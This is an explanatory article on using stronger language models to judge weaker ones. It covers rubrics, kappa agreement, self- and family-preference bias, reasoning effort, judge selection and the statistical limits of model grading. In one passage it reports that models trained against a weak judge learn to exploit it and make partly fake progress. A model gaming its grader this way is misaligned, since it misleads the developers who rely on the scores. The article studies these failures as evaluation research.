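# Stronger Language Models as Judges of Weaker Ones: Pairing, Temperature-Zero Scoring and Consistency

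## What a model judge does, and how it is paired with a worker

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one fragment (a token) at a time, choosing each token based on the probabilities it has computed for the possible continuations. A model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades what another language model, the worker, has written. The worker is usually the cheaper model. The judge's final output on one item is its verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a pass or fail.

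Much worker output needs no judge, because a short program can check a multiple-choice letter or run code against tests. But an essay, a summary or medical advice has no single right wording, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such metrics do badly on open-ended tasks. People can grade these answers, but human grading is slow and expensive, so a model judge can grade them instead. Developers now also use judges to label data and to supply feedback while training new models.

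### One item, from question to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave "LLM-as-a-judge" its name, includes a simple arithmetic example. Workers had to calculate how much a man spends on five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct answer is $280, but one worker answered $115 and another answered $295.

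The researchers put the question and the two answers in a prompt for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The prompt opens with instructions to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. That list is a crude rubric, a written statement of what counts as good. Many current prompts have a longer rubric that describes each score or lists separate points to check. The instructions then ask for a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed form, the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets.

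GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295, the second worker's figure, and chose B. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question without showing it any answers, it got $280.

In the last step, an ordinary program searches the judge's reply for the bracketed letter and records a win for B. Only that letter enters the score. Sometimes the program finds no letter. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model broke the required format in roughly 1% to 4% of cases. Whoever writes the program must decide how to handle these replies, and that choice can greatly affect the scores. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) audited the graders of benchmarks that include images, where the program reads a letter from the worker's own reply. Changing the fallback rule for unreadable replies moved measured accuracy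 by up to 22 percentage points, even though the replies were identical. The change had no effect on the scores of the three models that always gave a clean letter.

### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-guided judging

Li and colleagues write the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. In pointwise judging, the judge gets one candidate and scores it or decides whether it passes. In pairwise judging, it gets two and picks the better one, as in the bookstore case. A judge can also rank a longer list at once.

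Pairwise judging needs many more verdicts as workers are added, because n workers make n(n−1)/2 pairs on every question. Ten workers make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise judging needs only n verdicts per question, but according to Zheng and colleagues, it can miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, describes a way to judge fewer pairs in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It judges only a sample of the possible pairs, concentrates on workers with similar ratings, and fits a chess-style Elo rating to the results.

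In reference-guided judging, the prompt also contains a correct answer, so the judge can compare answers with a key, which is usually easier than solving the problem. The method works with one candidate answer or two. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. It failed 3 times when it solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers pasted its solution into the judging prompt as the reference. A reference written by the judge can be wrong, and current benchmarks generally use keys from human experts.

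Even with an answer key, someone has to decide what counts as a match. In Artificial Analysis' test of data-analysis agents, the prompt tells the judge to ignore thousands separators and currency symbols, to require any rounding the question specifies, and to accept any correct rounding if the question specifies none. A program then overrides the judge whenever the worker's number plainly equals the reference.

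### The MT-Bench result

The practice is accepted largely because of one finding by Zheng and colleagues, summarized as "over 80% agreement" between GPT-4 and human judges. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on 85% of comparisons, while two human voters agreed with each other on 81%.

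Those percentages leave out every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its preference when the answers swapped places. When those cases are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first question of each pair and 67% on the second. GPT-4 still looks about as good as another person. Agreement also depended on the workers being compared. It was about 70% for pairs of similar quality and close to 100% when one worker was far better.

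### Who judges whom now

The capacity gap is the difference in ability between judge and worker on a given task, and it is positive when the judge is more capable. In 2023, GPT-4 was more capable than nearly every model it graded, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that name their judge include positive, zero and negative gaps.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) pairs a worker with a much stronger judge. The worker is Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that answers students' questions about policy from retrieved documents, and the judge is GPT-5.4. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 0 to 2 for groundedness, which is whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

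On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians, the gap between judge and worker is close to zero for the leading models. GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting is again the judge, checking each reply against one rubric item at a time. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 itself, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older HealthBench, from 2025, still uses GPT-4.1 to judge every worker, however new, at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature sets how random a model's choice of tokens is).

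Negative gaps, where the judge is weaker than the worker, are common at the top of the public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium reasoning effort, to grade HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question academic exam, and AA-Omniscience, a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge. In the July scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), Luna at maximum effort scored 51 on the company's index of overall ability, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both benchmarks have reference answers, which is presumably why a weaker judge is acceptable. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment and replaced three older graders with it that August. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

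For long professional tasks with no simple answer key, the company uses more than one judge. On its legal benchmark, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade every criterion, and the company averages their scores.

### Able, consistent, right

Calling a judge weaker or stronger than the worker describes its relative ability. Its self-consistency and validity need separate evidence. Self-consistency is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on repeats of the same request. The flip rate measures this as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. Validity is how closely the verdicts match the truth or the judgment of qualified people.

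A judge that passes every answer never contradicts itself, so its flip rate is zero, but it is useless because it never catches a bad answer. Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee a valid verdict either, since GPT-4 could solve the bookstore sum and still judged it wrongly.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction using measurement theory from the social sciences. Random error makes repeated measurements differ and so reduces reliability, while systematic error pushes them all in the same direction and reduces validity. A user can average away much of the random error by collecting more verdicts, but this does not correct a systematic error such as a judge's preference for long answers.

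A judge can be consistent and still disagree with human raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Agreement among several judges doesn't show that they agree with people either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

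### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement with people is the obvious measure of validity, and it flatters judges when most answers deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
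| Person passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 answers, so observed agreement is 0.84. Now suppose each had handed out the same number of passes without reading anything. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

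κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The judge that passes everything would agree with this person on 80 of the 100 answers, only four fewer. Its chance agreement is also 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so its kappa is zero.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual bands, which *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) sets out, 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 or above is "substantial". These bands are conventions and do not establish whether a judge is good enough for a given purpose. Kappa can also be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In the same benchmark, which tests judges on workers' use of software tools, judges without a reference answer agreed with one another on 92.6% of verdicts, but their mean kappa was only 0.559.

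MT-Bench looks different after a similar correction. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4's 85% and 66% come to about 0.70 and 0.49. (This takes blind guessing as the baseline and not each rater's own habits, so it is a cousin of kappa and not kappa itself.)

Recent judges vary widely on this measure. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) had people regrade 100 items from each of two benchmarks without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They agreed with its pass/fail verdicts on 98% and 96% of the items, for kappas of 0.95 and 0.89. GPT-5.4 agreed with people far less when it judged the student chatbot in *Unjamming Deferrals*, even though it was much stronger than the worker. On a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, it scored 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. Its average groundedness score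 was almost identical to the human one, 1.667 against 1.632, but matching averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

### The case for a stronger judge

The standard advice is still to choose a judge stronger than the worker. A stronger model knows more, so it should catch errors that the worker could not catch in its own answer, and it should follow a long rubric more faithfully. Its price also matters less if the operator runs the worker on every request but sends the judge only a small sample. These arguments all need testing. Chehbouni and colleagues point to experiments in which judges applied their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which only the largest judges aligned with people, and another in which a panel of small judges agreed with human raters more closely than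 one large judge did. The cost argument also depends on the format of the evaluation. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and makes a separate judge call for every criterion, so 500 answers require 6,375 judge calls. Each call is far shorter than the worker's, though, because the judge doesn't see the source documents, which average 46 pages per task.

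## Choosing a judge: does a stronger model judge better?

The rule "use a stronger model than the one being judged" assumes that a model that can solve a problem can also tell whether another model has solved it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on questions whose answers a program can check. They used 11 open models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. The models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size ("72B" means 72 billion).

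Each model first attempted 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and wrote short programs (MBPP+). As a judge, it then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured judging accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

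Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 in programming, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose the correct answer in 92% of pairs, while Qwen2.5-3B did so in 54%.

Part of this correlation comes from the design, though, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A judge that always picked its own answer, without reading either one, would be right whenever that answer was correct, which happens more often for a better solver.

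A test with ready-made pairs of answers largely avoids this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, 350 items with labels for objective correctness, and on human preferences from MT-Bench. These are the kappas for seven of the judges:

| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 |
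| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 | 0.484 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.372 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.271 | 0.392 |

On JudgeBench, the larger and more expensive Claude and GPT-5.4 models judge much better than their smaller siblings, but GPT-4o scored 0.309, below the cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 0.325. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511, and the ranking is different, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth there but twentieth on JudgeBench. Extra ability helps when there is an error to find, but much less when the labels record people's preferences, probably because people disagree so often that even an excellent judge could not match them all.

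### The link on single questions

These results are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether a judge is right about the particular questions it can solve. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and several Gemini, Gemma and Mistral models. The judges marked each answer from three smaller worker models as correct or incorrect.

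Averaged over a whole dataset, better solvers again judged better. The pattern seemed to hold within datasets too. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly itself and 33% on questions it had got wrong. (F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that were deserved with the share of correct answers that it passed.)

But the judges were lenient. Llama 3.1 405B marked MMLU Pro answers as correct about 20 percentage points more often than they were. The questions a judge could solve were often easy ones that the worker had also got right, so a lenient judge scored well on them whether or not it used its ability to solve them. When the worker was wrong and the judge had solved the question itself, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60%. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake on the bookstore sum, misjudging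 a wrong answer to a problem it could solve.

To separate ability from leniency, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge solved it (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the worker's answer was correct (A). They then computed the partial correlation between G and J, which removes whatever both of them owe to A:

r(G,J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

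A value near 1 would mean that a judge gets the verdict right on the questions it can solve and wrong on the others, regardless of whether the worker was correct. Of the 33 values for 11 judges on three datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. So a model's score as a solver helps predict its average quality as a judge, but is a poor guide to which of its verdicts to trust.

### Solving first, then judging

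The same researchers propose a way to make judges use what they know, which they call self-reference. It has four steps:

1. The judge answers the question in a separate call, before it sees the worker's answer.
2. A program pastes the judge's answer into the judging prompt as the reference.
3. The prompt tells the judge to solve the question again step by step, and to compare its result with both the reference and the worker's final answer.
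4. The judge explains its decision briefly and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

In their example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and bakes 5 into a pie. The judge's earlier answer, now used as the reference, is 17, and the worker's answer is 11. Because the judge can compare the two numbers, a persuasive line of working that ends in 11 is less likely to mislead it.

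Lin and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to judges' sensitivity to the answer they are grading. Self-reference probably works because the judge writes its reference before seeing that answer, so the answer can't influence the reference, and most of the job becomes a comparison. With self-reference, the partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. Zheng and colleagues had earlier used the same idea, giving GPT-4 its own solutions to mathematics questions.

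Self-reference can raise the correlation without improving the judging, however. If the reference is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer for not matching it. That error also raises the correlation, because the judge now fails on exactly the questions it cannot solve. On MMLU Pro, self-reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could solve more than about half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. The method does reliably make a judge's performance more predictable, so an operator who uses it can choose a judge by its score as a solver with more confidence. Lin and colleagues tested it only on pointwise verdicts about correctness, so it may not carry over to comparing two essays.

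### When the prompt contains the correct answer

A judge may need less ability when it has a trustworthy reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on this easier task. The workers had answered questions about web pages, technical documents, corporate filings and similar material, mostly using retrieved passages. Three human experts and every judge then compared each of 1,994 answers with the reference answer and gave it no credit, partial credit or full credit.

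A judge had to pass two tests to reach the top tier. First, its scores had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 managed this. Correlation ignores a constant error, though, so a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can still pass. The second test therefore used Cohen's kappa, and compared the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another, which averaged 0.801:

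z = (judge's kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of human kappa

The 27 judges with a z above −1 made the top tier. Four of them had a z above 1, which means they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed among themselves. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent", though the test did not measure self-consistency.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.880, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-4.5 came fourth with 0.874. The gap of 0.006 is too small to show that Llama was better, but GPT-4.5's greater general ability brought no visible benefit. Other results are stronger evidence of this. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat missed the top tier, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b reached it. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the correlation rose from 0.800 for the 8B model to 0.868 for the 70B model, then fell slightly to 0.862 for the 405B model.

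Size still mattered among the smallest models. Gemma 3 1B scored only 0.614, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.02, which made it useless as a judge. A judge has to recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Once it can do that, knowing more about the subject helps little if it is already given the correct answer.

Mixtral 8x22B shows how much depends on the reference. It had the highest kappa of all 54 judges here, 0.813, and the lowest of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, 0.271. (Mixtral had also written some of the answers in Han and colleagues' test, which may have helped it.)

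The same thing happens with much harder material. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges 200 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems, each with a reference solution. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail grades on 87.5% of them, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, which suggests the three models are about equal. Judging all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse than both expensive models, at 79.5%.

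Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference trailed the best models by about 10%. Even with a reference, Opus and Gemini followed the finer human grades, from 0 to 7, more closely than the cheap judges did, so an operator who needs only a pass or fail can save more than one who needs a score.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found similarly small differences among ten recent reasoning models. The judges received difficult exam questions, the correct answers and 600 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and every combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. These figures are partly circular, because the study treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors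 were wrong answers that it accepted, whereas some other judges erred mainly by rejecting correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that a preference for answers from a related model may be part of the reason.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, and family preference extends this to output from related models. A judge is right to choose its own answer when that answer is better, which Chen and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. They call self-preference harmful when the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one.

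Strong models often choose their own answers both when those answers are correct and when they are wrong. One percentage measures how many of a judge's votes for itself are legitimate, and the other measures how often it chooses itself when its answer is wrong, so both can be high. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, each with exactly one correct answer (the numbers are invented). Its own answer is correct in 95 pairs, and it chooses itself in 92 of them. In the other 5 pairs its answer is wrong, and it still chooses itself in 4. Then 92 of its 96 votes for itself, or 96%, are legitimate, but it also chooses itself in 80% of the pairs where its answer is wrong.

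On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's and Llama-3.3-70B's choices of their own answers were legitimate. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The 86% figure is uncertain because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents and the large model made few mistakes. It chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the opponents, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. On MMLU, where models made more mistakes, the larger ones were again generally more likely to choose their own wrong answer over a right one, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 73% of the time.

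None of this proves that the judge favours an answer because it is its own. A question that a model gets wrong is usually one that it also finds hard to judge, and it might have fallen for the same mistake in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the correct opponent, and measured how much the judge's probability of choosing the wrong answer fell:

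self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, a probability of 54% shrank to an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 questions. The remainder was not zero. On MMLU it was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B, and larger models still tended to show more of it. An operator should worry about both parts. Whether a judge passes a wrong answer out of confusion or because the answer is its own, the verdict is equally wrong, but only the second problem goes away with a judge from another family. (The first becomes more serious when the worker is as good as the judge.)

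Newer studies find that judges also favour answers from models in their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own family by about as much. This measure compares judges with one another and not with the truth, so it cannot separate legitimate from harmful preference. Without a rubric, the bias persisted in seven of the eight judges, so the rubric was not causing it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is hardly a safeguard.

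A judge can favor answers from its own model family without being told who wrote them, if it responds to how they are written. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from several families of open models evaluated candidates from every family, and judges from each family favored their own. The researchers also calculated the probability each judge assigned to the text it evaluated. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family were on average about twice as probable as tokens in answers from other families, and this difference statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect.

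A judge's bias toward its own model family is not always large enough to matter. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge systems built on GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. Gemini scored GPT-5.4's descriptions higher than GPT-5.4 did, 0.58 against 0.48. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge scored it, but the ranking of the four systems stayed the same. A bias of that size will not change the winner when the workers' scores are far apart, but it could easily do so when they are close.

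### Does more reasoning improve the verdict?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and many let the operator set how much they reason. This offers another way to get a better judge without changing models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved verdicts most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little, and sometimes made verdicts worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The benefit also shrank as the models grew, since the larger ones already judged better without it.

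*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 as judges, from Luna (the smallest) to Sol (the largest), at different effort settings. Each judge read the full record of an AI agent using a computer, often hundreds of screenshots. For every step, it decided which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for 305 tasks. The table gives each judge's average agreement score out of 100 (a balanced form of F1) at each effort setting. Humans scored 95.4.

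| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 |
| Low | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| High | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| Total cost at maximum | $250 | $155 | $15 |

More reasoning effort usually helped, and Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort while costing 22% less. But a little reasoning could be worse than none, and Terra beat its no-reasoning score only at settings above high. More reasoning also made Sol overlook infeasible subgoals more often. Infeasible verdicts made up 15.3% of the human labels, but only 9.7% of Sol's verdicts without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

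When a reference answer is available, more reasoning effort may not improve a judge's decisions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no difference in accuracy between low and medium effort. In Grayzel's test on proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people equally often at its default and high settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. However, GPT-OSS-120B improved a lot with more reasoning on the same proofs.

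Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer 71% of the time when it answered immediately and 56% when it reasoned step by step. A version trained for long reasoning did so 35% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their control and found no reliable benefit, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference. Reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for using a judge from another model family.

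The choice of judge matters more when its verdicts are used to train the worker, because the worker can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges trained to reason at low and medium effort. Models trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from it sooner, but according to a stronger judge, more of their apparent progress was fake. A low-effort setting that is adequate for a one-off evaluation may therefore be inadequate for training.

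### A selection procedure

The choice of judge depends first on whether the operator has reliable reference answers to put in the prompt. If so, the shortlist can include cheap models with good reading comprehension. If not, it should consist of the models that do best at the worker's own task. A general leaderboard is a rough substitute for measuring this, and a ranking from human preferences such as MT-Bench is a bad one when the job is to find errors. It is better to test each candidate on a sample of the actual questions with known answers. Candidates that get about half of them wrong are risky judges without a reference, and self-reference will probably not fix that.

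Next, the operator should remove every model in the worker's family from consideration as a judge, including larger models, which are often the most convenient choice. This is easy with one worker. When the operator is comparing workers from several companies, no judge from those companies is neutral, so the operator can use a model from an outside family or a panel of judges from different families.

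The remaining candidates should then judge the same set of real worker answers, which qualified people have already labelled. The set needs plenty of wrong answers, because passing wrong answers was the most common failure in Lin and colleagues' results. In Grayzel's sample, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human graders 71.5% of the time, so the operator should compare the judges by kappa rather than raw agreement. Counting false passes and false fails separately shows which kind of mistake each judge makes.

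With 200 items and agreement of about 86%, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 items it is about 2. In Grayzel's comparison, GPT-OSS-120B led on 200 proofs but fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full 1,000, by 84.2% to 87.3%. Candidates with close scores should count as tied. The operator can choose the cheapest of them and check it on a second set of items not used in the selection. The trials should all use the prompt, scale and reasoning effort planned for the real evaluation. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the toxicity of sentences under 12 combinations of prompt and scale, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two.

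## When the worker is as good as the judge

Choosing the strongest suitable judge does not help much when the worker is also one of the strongest models. This happens whenever a company releases a new leading model and an older one has to grade it. The new model will get some questions right that the judge gets wrong, and the judge is likely to mark it down on those questions unless the prompt includes the correct answer.

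In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) tested how a ranking changes when some workers are as good as the judge or better. They took MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an official answer key, and replaced the key with GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct. The workers included GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and two hypothetical models, made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 percentage points. GPT-4's key badly distorted the ranking. A key from Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, also badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models on a public leaderboard.

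A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. A judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 84 right. Three workers also get those 84 right, and differ only on the other 16:

| Worker | Correct answers | Correct by the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats all 16 of the judge's errors | 84 | 100 |
| Repeats 6 of them | 94 | 90 |
| Repeats none | 100 | 84 |

On these 16 questions, a worker that disagrees with the judge must be right, so each extra correct answer loses the worker a mark. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses under these conditions. Real workers also miss some questions that the judge gets right, so their ranking is more likely to be scrambled than exactly reversed.

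Which questions the judge gets wrong can matter more than how many. When the researchers used a key that was right only 60% of the time but whose errors were random, it ranked the models almost perfectly. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, work out when a weak judge can still rank workers without any true labels. Let b be a worker's true accuracy, p the share of its correct answers that the judge passes, and q the share of its wrong answers that the judge fails. Then

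judged pass rate = (1 − q) + b(p + q − 1)

If p and q are the same for every worker and add up to more than 1, a better worker always gets a higher pass rate, although that rate may be far from the worker's true accuracy. The result still holds if each judge treats only its own answers differently, as long as there are at least two judges and four workers. With three or more score levels, it generally fails, even with unlimited verdicts. A worker with many middling scores might be better or worse than one with a mix of high and low scores, depending on the judge's errors at each level. An operator with a weak judge and no labels should therefore prefer pass/fail verdicts to a five-point scale.

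A strong worker breaks the condition even for pass/fail verdicts, because many of its additional correct answers are on questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge therefore fails a larger share of the strong worker's correct answers than of a weaker worker's, so p falls as b rises. This can happen even when the agreement rate is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if verdicts match the truth 85% of the time, the pass rate can be 15 points too high for one worker and 15 points too low for another. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

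### Combining a few true labels with many verdicts

The usual remedy is to have people label a small random sample of the answers and use those labels to correct the judge. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method called prediction-powered inference. People label n answers, and the judge gives verdicts on those n and on N others. The estimate of the worker's accuracy is

estimate = H + λ(J_N − J_n)

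Here H is the share of the n answers that people marked correct, J_n is the judge's pass rate on the same answers, and J_N is its pass rate on the others. If the judge passes a larger share of the labelled answers than of the others, the labelled sample was probably a little better than average, so the formula adjusts H down. The judge's overall bias cancels out on average, since it affects J_n and J_N alike.

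The weight λ sets how far to trust the judge. At zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best weight is

λ = Cov(truth, verdict) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(verdict))

With this weight, the judge makes the n labels worth as much as a larger number of labels would be without it. They gain by a factor of

1 / (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where r is the correlation between verdict and truth on this worker's answers. When verdicts are plentiful, this is close to 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33 labels, 0.7 makes it worth about 2, and 0.9 makes it worth about 5.3. Beyond a certain point, collecting more verdicts brings almost nothing.

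Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker answers 10,200 questions and is right 90% of the time. The judge fails all the worker's wrong answers and one in nine of its correct ones, so it passes 80% of the answers and its verdicts are right 90% of the time. People label 200 of the answers and mark 91% of them correct. The judge passes 83% of those 200 and 80% of the remaining 10,000. The best weight is about 0.49, so the estimate is 91 + 0.49 × (80 − 83), or 89.5%.

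With the 200 labels alone, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points either way. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts at the best weight reduces it to 3.1 points, the same as having about 354 labels. Giving the verdicts full weight (λ = 1) would leave the margin at 4.2 points, no better than using the labels alone.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that a cleverer correction cannot do much better when the judge is no more accurate than the worker. Their theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the worker's answers are correct. In that case r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An operator who would have needed 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

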